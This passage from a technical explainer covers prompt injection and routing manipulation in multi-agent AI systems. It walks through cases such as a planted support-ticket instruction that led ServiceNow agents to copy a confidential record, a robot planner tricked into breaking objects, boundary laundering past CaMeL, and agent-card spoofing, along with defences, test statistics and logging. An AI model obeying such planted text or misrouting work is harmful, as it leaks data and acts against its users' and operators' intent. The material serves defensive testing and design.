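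Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found the same weakness in a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist system of workplace agents. Using an account with few rights, he planted text in a support ticket. An administrator then asked an agent to process the ticket. That agent couldn't edit records, but the planted text included an instruction to look for other agents that could. The orchestrator found one, which copied a confidential ticket into Costello's own ticket. The agents acted with the administrator's rights because, by default, they use the rights of whoever started the conversation.

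ServiceNow's injection protection was on throughout. The company clarified its documentation and told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended. In The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025), Costello blames default settings rather than a bug in the AI. AppOmni, which sells monitoring for such systems, gives no success rate.

### Harmful work for a robot that saw nothing

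*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tests a planner that controls several robots in a simulated kitchen. At each step, one model call receives what all the robots have seen and returns an action for each. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. The study covers 252 runs, but most conditions had only five.

Two robots, Alice and Bob, had to put groceries in the fridge. The researchers added a false notice to Alice's observations saying that a mug and an egg were contaminated and had to be broken. Bob's observations did not include the notice, but Bob took part in the breaking in all five runs and did more of it than Alice (an average of 2.0 harmful actions against 0.6). In three of the runs, the team also finished putting away the groceries, so a check on the assigned task would have found nothing wrong. When the researchers repeated the test, Bob took part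 in three of five runs.

A notice shown only to Bob never affected Alice. With three robots, a notice shown to the first affected each of the others in 60% of runs, while a notice shown to the last affected neither. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the model having already written Alice's action when it reaches Bob's notice. That conflicts with their description of the system, in which the model receives all the observations before it writes any action. The model may instead tend to give extra work to robots later in the list. When both robots had the notice, Bob averaged 7.2 harmful actions and Alice 2.4. There is therefore only weak evidence for the advice to put robots that read untrusted text at the end of the list.

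A separate model call for each robot worked better. Bob then took no harmful actions in five runs, although Alice still followed the notice. The team broke half of the targeted objects instead of 90%. But the robots still shared a memory. Text that presented the harmful act as part of Bob's own task entered that memory in all five runs, and in one of them Bob acted on it after the groceries were done. Ending a robot's session as soon as its task is complete would prevent such late actions.

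### Fourteen attack routes

In the workshop paper *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a six-agent system that analyses financial filings. They identified 14 routes by which planted text could reach an agent and tried 50 attack texts on each. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope. Routing manipulation, in which text makes the orchestrator send a task to an unsuitable agent, succeeded 32% of the time. For example, the orchestrator might send compliance work to the code agent, which has no compliance checks.

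These rates probably overstate how often the attacks would work on any one system. Paul and Nandy ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all old models, and reported only the highest of the three results. Even if the models were equally vulnerable, the highest result would tend to exceed the true rate by chance. If an attack's true success rate were 25% on each model, the highest of three rates, each measured over 50 attempts, would average about 30%.

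They then added four defences, separately and together. The table gives attack success by where the planted text enters.

| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool results (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestrator's coordination (3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filtering at each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
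| Limited permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Alerts for unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Routing manipulation belongs to the last column. Alerts helped most there because a separate program flagged departures from the normal pattern of which agents write to which.

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut overall success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The first figure matches the average of the top row, weighted by the number of routes. The second doesn't match the bottom row, which gives

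$$\frac{3\times 3.8+4\times 4.6+4\times 1.2+3\times 3.4}{14}=3.2\%$$

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both figures come from a fixed set of attack texts, and Paul and Nandy expect attackers to do better if they adapt to the defences.

The defences added 0.225 seconds to a 4.8-second job. Paul and Nandy don't report how many ordinary tasks the defended system still completed, which matters more than the delay. The filter has a false-positive rate of 2.3%. If that applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical job, about 29% of jobs with no attack would have at least one message flagged.

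### Why an honest agent's signature doesn't help

Agents can sign their messages, as owners sign their cards, to stop an outsider from posing as the research agent. But in the Lisbon attack the research agent itself wrote the summary, including the planted text, so its signature is valid. If the agent has a high trust weight, the planted text gets that weight too.

Signing therefore made no difference to attacks through tool results, which still succeeded 43% of the time. The fall from 31% to 2.8% for attacks through messages between agents is harder to explain. Paul and Nandy argue that an attacker can't forge a signature by injecting instructions, but one of their four attack routes is a compromised agent that puts instructions in its own output, which it can do without forging a signature. Their signed messages also carried a record of the earlier agents and tasks that contributed to them.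 That record may explain part of the fall, but the paper doesn't test it separately.

The receiver needs the source of the content as well as the identity of the sender. A summary based on a web page should count as untrusted text no matter which agent signed it.

### Fixing the plan and separating data from instructions

CaMeL, a 2025 design for single agents, applies this rule with two models and an ordinary program. The planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes every step as code. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into the program's variables, which the planning model never receives. The program can also check each value's origin before a tool uses it. In an example from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2026), a web page alters a recipient's address, and such a check can block the transfer.

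CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, even if the text would fool either of its models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* recommends this general approach of securing the system while assuming the model is vulnerable.

But Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the guarantee can fail when one protected agent calls another. They built a system of three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2 and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to e-mail the data to someone else. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans. The orchestrator's program then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator's requests as trusted, so its planning model read the planted instruction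 and added an e-mail step.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also proved that whenever a system has at least two agents and one untrusted tool, and agents can pass any tool's result to any other agent, some user request lets untrusted text change the plan.

The multi-CaMeL defense splits each request between agents into an instruction and the data it refers to. The instruction might be "send the supplied text to the supplied recipient", and the program blocks it if any of its wording depends on a tool's output. The text and the recipient are passed separately, where the receiving agent's planning model can't see them.

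They tested this on 949 attacks per model, and every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

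Securing each agent provided most of the protection on this benchmark, since laundering was rare. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, perhaps only because the attacks were too weak.

Untrusted text can still affect which of the plan's existing steps run. If the plan says to use a second hotel agent when the first has no rooms, a false "no rooms" message sends the booking to the second agent without breaking any rule. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and multi-CaMeL doesn't prevent it. The design also covers only systems where each agent takes requests from a single parent, and its program can miss some indirect ways in which a value depends on untrusted text.

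### What a fixed plan costs

Plans written in advance fail when the need for a step becomes clear only after the agent has read something. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and Multi-CaMeL by a further 0.85.

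Fixed plans suit other tasks much less well. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks that all require an agent to change its plan along the way. Some third-party instructions in these tasks are helpful, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for their attack tests, need such changes. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the share of tasks completed without an attack and the second is the attack success rate. All the tests used single agents.

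| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% / 38% | 52% / 21% | 60% / 12% |
| CaMeL (fixed plan) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| DRIFT (initial plan, with checked changes) | 30% / 1% | 37% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| Progent (permissions updated during the task) | 7% / 2% | 25% / 2% | 13% / 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security here is worthless because it completed none of the tasks, and an agent that completes nothing can do little harm. The setup may have contributed to these results. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance before CaMeL worked reasonably well. Still, *Learning to Inject* (2026) criticizes fixed plans in general for giving up the flexibility that makes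 agents useful.

Training a model to resist injection avoids this drawback. In *SecPO* (2026), a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained this way completed 43 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks, as many as the untrained version. The training made attacks much less successful but can't guarantee that a new attack will fail. An operator could use a trained model for open-ended research and a fixed plan for payments, where the steps are predictable and mistakes are expensive.

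### Permitted hand-offs

A system can also leave the plan open but restrict which agents may pass work to each other. Ordinary code keeps a list of permitted hand-offs and blocks all others, however persuasive the request. Costello recommends a version of this for Now Assist, dividing agents into small teams so that an agent that reads tickets can't recruit one that edits records.

A list of permitted pairs isn't enough when everything passes through an orchestrator. Six agents have 30 possible one-way hand-offs, or ten if the five specialists may exchange messages only with the orchestrator. But all 20 routes from one specialist to another still exist through the orchestrator. In the Lisbon example, the false error report travels from the research agent to the orchestrator and then to the code agent, and both hand-offs are on the list.

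The rule therefore has to depend on what the orchestrator has already read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains machine-checked proofs about one such rule, which permanently removes every tool that an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proofs cover injections that each trigger a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. They don't cover an untrusted planner, a tool whose reply depends on the call, or a model that uses a secret or a monitor's response to determine when to obey an injection.

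Under this rule, the travel assistant could no longer assign payments once it opened its first hotel page, so it couldn't pay for the hotel it found. A second orchestrator that has read no web pages could take over. It would receive only the hotel's registered identifier, the dates and the price, in fields that accept nothing else. The first orchestrator could still pick a bad hotel, but it couldn't pass a new instruction to the second.

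### Limits on each agent's permissions

Permissions limit the harm from a wrong assignment. In Paul and Nandy's system, the retrieval agent could search documents but not run code, and the code agent could run code but not open the compliance database. The software that connects agents to tools enforced these limits, so even an agent fully controlled by an attacker couldn't exceed them. In their tests, the software blocked every attempt.

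Attacks on the orchestrator's coordination still succeeded 16% of the time, because an agent can do harm with tools it is supposed to have. The record-editing agent in Now Assist was allowed to edit records, and it acted as a confused deputy with an administrator's rights. To prevent that, the system would have to track where each instruction came from and limit the task to the rights of whoever supplied it.

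Permissions are also hard to set. Progent had low completion rates on AgentDyn largely because it misidentified which of more than 30 tools a task would need. Its errors built up over long tasks until it had blocked nearly every useful tool. Fixed roles like Paul and Nandy's avoid this problem when each agent's work is narrow and predictable.

For the riskiest tools, Costello recommends a supervised mode in which a person approves each action. In the *Learning to Inject* experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which blocked attacks that relied on immediate action. But people who are asked often may start approving without reading, so an operator should reserve approval requests for actions such as payments.

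### Eligible for a task or first in the ranking

Whether an agent may ever do a certain kind of task is a question of eligibility. Ranking then compares the eligible agents. If *E* is the set of eligible agents and *s<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s score, the router picks

$$a=\arg\max_{i\in E} s_i$$

Untrusted text may affect the scores, but the set of eligible agents, *E*, should depend only on what the operator has decided or verified. Suppose three hotel agents are eligible, with true competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. An attacker who completely controls the ranking can reduce the competence of the chosen agent by at most 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If only one agent is eligible to make payments, no text can reassign a payment to another agent, although it might still change the amount or the payee.

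In Now Assist, an agent was eligible if it was marked as discoverable and belonged to the same team. Agents published to the same channel met both conditions by default, so suitability alone decided which one was chosen. The record-editing agent was the most suitable for the injected task of copying text into a ticket, so only a stricter eligibility rule, not a more accurate ranking, would have excluded it.

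Strict eligibility rules can also exclude good agents. If the best hotel agent is new and the operator hasn't approved it yet, every user gets the second-best one. The operator could admit new agents quickly to tasks such as searching for hotels, and require much more evidence before letting them handle money.

### What a delegation contract can enforce

A delegation contract sets the terms on which one agent gives a task to another. In Prakash's design, it specifies the objective, success criteria, budget, deadline, safety constraints and how many times the task may be passed on. It also specifies whether the client rejects a result that breaks these terms and keeps a copy to inspect, or accepts it and logs the violation.

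Suppose a contract allows 6,000 tokens and the agent reports using 8,200. The client's software rejects the result, but the agent has already done the work. An agent that doesn't recognise contracts does the task as usual. Prakash therefore describes contracts as a way to express a policy rather than enforce it.

A client can enforce only the terms it can check or control itself. It has its own clock for the deadline, and it can refuse to pay more than the agreed price. The agent reports its own token count, which may be false. Prakash's software records the limit on delegation but doesn't enforce it, so a hotel agent could pass the booking to an unknown agent without telling the client. The success criteria are free text, so a person or another model has to judge whether they were met, and a model judging this will read whatever the agent wrote.

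Contracts help against injection only if the client sets the terms before the orchestrator reads any untrusted text. If the orchestrator's model writes a new contract for each assignment, a planted error report can influence the objective and budget as easily as the choice of agent. A contract based on the user's original request might allow one Lisbon hotel for at most $600. Ordinary code that controls the payment card would refuse a $900 charge, but it would approve a $590 charge for the wrong hotel unless it also checked the booking.

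## Testing whether routing can be manipulated

An operator that has set permissions and eligibility rules still needs to know how much outsiders can influence the remaining routing choices. A useful test changes only one signal and keeps every agent's real ability fixed. The operator can't judge outside influence from the share of jobs an agent wins, since a popular agent may just be good.

### Changing one signal at a time

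The tester sends the same requests to a private copy of the system several times, changing only the signal under test, such as one sentence in a description or ten extra ratings. The software behind each agent, the model that chooses among the agents and the order in which they are listed stay the same.

Suppose a travel service has two hotel agents. A large one books 90% of ordinary requests correctly, but only 50% of requests for step-free rooms. A small one manages 60% and 90%. Its description doesn't mention step-free rooms. The tester sends 160 ordinary requests and 40 for step-free rooms, using three versions of the small agent's description (all numbers invented):

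| Small agent's description | Ordinary requests won | Step-free requests won | Share of all requests | Routing regret | Expected failed bookings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 16 | 10 | 13% | 0.084 | 37 |
| True sentence about step-free rooms added | 16 | 36 | 26% | 0.032 | 26 |
| Unsupported claim to be the most reliable added | 42 | 10 | 26% | 0.123 | 45 |

Regret here is the average competence lost per request. In the last row, 42 ordinary requests lose 0.3 each and 30 step-free requests lose 0.4 each, so the regret is (12.6 + 12)/200 = 0.123.

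Both additions double the small agent's share. With the true sentence, the small agent gains requests that it handles well, and regret falls. With the boast, it gains 26 of the 144 ordinary requests that previously went to the large agent, an attack success rate of 18%, and regret rises. An operator who looked only at the share would mistake an honest improvement for an attack.

The tester should also run the original description twice to see how much the choices vary by chance, and try a neutral rewording, because length and tone alone can sway a model. The agent's search rank shows where a change takes effect. If the agent's share rises but its rank stays the same, the change affected the choosing model. Regret doesn't capture some harms, so the tester can also put invented passport numbers in the requests and check where they end up.

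Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran such a test in *Standing, Not Truth* on models that choose between two software packages. In the attack, one package's description falsely stated that its rival was no longer being developed. Without that sentence, the two models made no errors in 180 trials. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 90 trials, and gpt-oss-120B did so in 66 of 90. When gpt-oss had to install a package instead of naming one, its choice differed in 26% of cases, sometimes shifting toward the attacker's package and sometimes away from it. A routing test should therefore record which agent actually gets the task.

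Honest cases also show how often a defence changes choices when there is no attack. Louck and colleagues' defence removes sentences in which a publisher makes claims about someone else's package. When applied only to flagged descriptions, it stopped 130 of 131 previously successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. Deleting every description changed 13–21% of honest choices. The sentence-removal defence doesn't cover claims an owner makes about its own product, such as the Einstein card's accuracy figure.

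### A2ASecBench

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, built a test suite for A2A systems and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It covers six attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Success | Success with a guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent card spoofing | Publishes near-copies of a genuine card | 82–83% | Not reported |
| Capability cloaking | Advertises harmless skills and hides others | 100% | Not reported |
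| Cycle overflow | Makes agents pass a task back and forth endlessly | 100% | 66–73% |
| Half-open task flooding | Starts many tasks that wait for further input | 100% | 85–91% |
| Agent-side request forgery | Gets an agent to open a private internal address | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Returns a document containing a script | 100% | 91–94% |

The ranges cover travel, healthcare and finance. The guardrail was NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, placed between the user and the system.

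For the spoofing tests, a language model writes an ordinary card and then ten copies, each with one small change, such as a lookalike letter in the name or a different web address. For most other attacks, a model writes requests based on a description of the attack and the system. Each domain has 100 harmless tasks and 100 cases for each of five attacks. To test cloaking, Li and colleagues added one cloaked agent to the system and reran the harmless tasks. The system's score fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance.

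The tests used the A2A project's official sample system, with a host agent and three remote agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The spoofing test also used GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. Newer models have replaced all five. Where they applied, most of the attacks also worked every time on two other agent frameworks.

The spoofing rate should be compared with chance. A model that picks at random among *k* fakes and one genuine card picks a fake with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 91% for ten fakes. The measured rate was 82–83%, so the model did slightly better than chance. In a separate test with three fakes, the rate was 76%, compared with 75% by chance. Under the standard instructions, the model only had to choose a card that could do the task, and a copy with a slightly different version number looks just as capable. The result shows that a model can't identify the genuine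 card from such text, but not that the model preferred the fakes. That inability is a reason to check signatures against known keys.

The 100% figures also depend on how the suite defines success. It counted cloaking as successful if the system failed to detect the cloaked agent, and the sample system had no component for detecting one. It counted script injection as successful if the document reached the client, whether or not the script ran.

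### Injections that stay close to the task

An orchestrator that sends a hotel booking to the wrong hotel agent still does what the user asked, with one detail changed. Many injection tests instead use a command unrelated to the task, such as changing the user's password during a bank transfer. A model can learn to reject such commands because they are out of place, but still accept a change that fits the task.

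*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced NTBench to measure this difference. A language model takes a task and its correct result, writes a similar result that is wrong or harmful, and adds an instruction meant to produce it. In one case, the user wants a recurring payment of 50 and the injection specifies 51. In another, the user wants to star one software project and the injection specifies a different one. The second case closely resembles misrouting because the action is right and only its object is wrong.

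An attack counts as successful if at least one of three attempts works and the same deviation doesn't occur without the injection. These are the success rates on AgentDyn, the benchmark of tasks that require agents to change their plans:

| Model | Fixed commands | Wrong but similar result | Harmful but similar result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 6.3% | 31.6% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |
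| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0% | 41.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.0% | 43.4% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 35.3% | 11.8% |

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Gong and colleagues note that a similar-result attack usually counts as successful once the model makes the specified tool call, while a fixed command has to change the simulated environment. But the gap remained on tasks that involve only reading a document, where a language model judged both kinds of attack. Meta-SecAlign, which was trained to resist injection, followed fixed commands in 3.2% of cases and instructions for a wrong but similar answer in 36.7%.

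NTBench doesn't test how an orchestrator chooses between agents, so these rates aren't capture rates. They do suggest that a routing test should use injections that name a plausible rival agent for the same task. An orchestrator that ignores every password command may still follow one of these.

### What a small sample can show

If the true capture rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no captures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result reasonably permits:

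$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 60 trials results in a capture, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the capture rate is 4.9%. An operator with 10,000 bookings a month could see no captures in the test and still lose nearly 500 bookings a month. At the same confidence level, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a capture, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

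When some attacks succeed, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the measured rate, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Paul and Nandy measured a routing manipulation rate of 32% in 50 trials, which gives an interval of 21% to 46%. They reported only the highest of three models' results, and the interval doesn't correct for that. In the robot experiment by Nagaraja and colleagues, Bob took no harmful actions in five runs with separate model calls, so the true rate could be as high as 43%.

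The more familiar formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), is a poor choice for such tests. When a test records zero captures, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the capture rate is known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

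These formulas assume independent trials, but 100 phrasings of one Lisbon booking are not independent. If the attack depends on something particular to that booking, all 100 may succeed or fail together. The tester should use many different bookings and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between them.

Comparing two descriptions takes more trials than the size of the effect might suggest. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

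$$n=7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

requests. The rise from 13% to 26% in the hotel example needs about 142, so 200 were enough. A rise from 13% to 16% would need about 2,200. Sending the same requests to both versions usually reduces these numbers, because it removes the variation between requests.

### Attackers who revise their text

A fixed set of attacks measures how often texts written in advance succeed. A real attacker can revise a text after seeing the result, and needs only one version to work. If each new version has an independent 2% chance of success, 50 versions give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds.

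In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from live websites and replayed them on web-browsing agents. The unchanged injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. When a program revised them after each failure, they succeeded on 79% of tasks on average and on 95% for the most vulnerable agent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap on Qwen3-4B, a small model, where defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks let through up to 50% of revised ones.

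A low attack success rate may also be weak evidence that a defence works. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have appeared highly effective.

A failed search for a better attack doesn't prove that none exists. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to optimise attacks against its own defence. In most cases the search had no successes to learn from, and the paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. Adaptation doesn't always help the attacker, though. Texts that an attacker rewrote to pass Louck and colleagues' check changed only 1.7% of choices.

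A routing test should include an attacker that can revise its text, and the report should state how many attempts the attacker had and what feedback it saw. Both should match what a real provider would have. In many marketplaces, a provider can see usage statistics but not the router's scores. The tester should test the finished text on requests that the attacker didn't use while revising it.

### What to log

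An operator needs a record of each routing decision to find out which real bookings an attacker has already captured, because tests on a copy of the system can't reveal this. An ordinary log might show only that the hotel agent received a task at 10:15. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) compared a log of this kind with a record that also listed the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them. An auditor could answer all six of Chernov's questions from the fuller record, but only two from the ordinary log.

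For the Lisbon booking, the record should contain:

- every candidate the search returned, with its rank, and any agent that a filter removed
- each score, rating and test result, and a copy of each description as the model read it
- who wrote or measured each of these signals, and when
- the eligibility rules, search settings, prompt and scoring formula, with the exact version of each and of every model involved
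- the chosen agent, the tasks it passed on and the outcome

Rules change, and *Faramesh* (2026) explains that without the versions, nobody can tell afterwards whether a rule permitted an action at the time or no rule covered it.

Suppose the operator learns that one person controls 80 reviewers. It finds 900 earlier decisions that used their ratings and recalculates each decision without those ratings. If the winner changes in 140 of them, those were probably manipulated, and the operator can contact the affected travellers. Without a record of who gave each rating, the operator couldn't find the 900 decisions.

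When a language model made the choice, the operator can repeat the decision 20 times with the suspect sentence and 20 times without it, since there is no formula to recalculate. If the model picks the agent 18 times with the sentence and 3 times without it, the sentence probably decided the original choice. If the provider has retired that version of the model, repeating the test on a newer version gives only a rough indication.

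Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, built a router that records every score, threshold and branch it uses. They warn that even this complete record will show nothing wrong if a detector gives a real attack a harmless score. They also suggest adding a fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one, so that later changes to the log are visible.

Bookings that pass through several agents are harder to trace. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, the Internet's main standards body, existing logs don't consistently show who delegated what to whom. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with required fields for the agent's identity, action, outcome and trust level, but it is also a draft. Until a standard exists, an operator can give each booking one identifier and require every agent it runs to pass that identifier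 on.

### When to retest

A change of model is the clearest reason to retest. In Louck and colleagues' pilot, the false sentence about a rival succeeded from 0% to 100% of the time across eight model versions. Newer or larger models weren't consistently safer. When the models had to install a package, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's in 72 trials, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43 of 72.

The operator should also retest after changing the embedding model, the prompt, the shortlist length or the scoring formula. Opening the registry to new providers, or accepting ratings from a new source, lets more people write the signals. Giving an agent access to payments doesn't change its chance of being selected, but it makes each capture more harmful.

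Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge, for instance when a provider updates a hosted model or a competitor rewrites its card. About 20 test requests a day are usually enough to catch a large shift, such as a rise in the capture rate to 10%.
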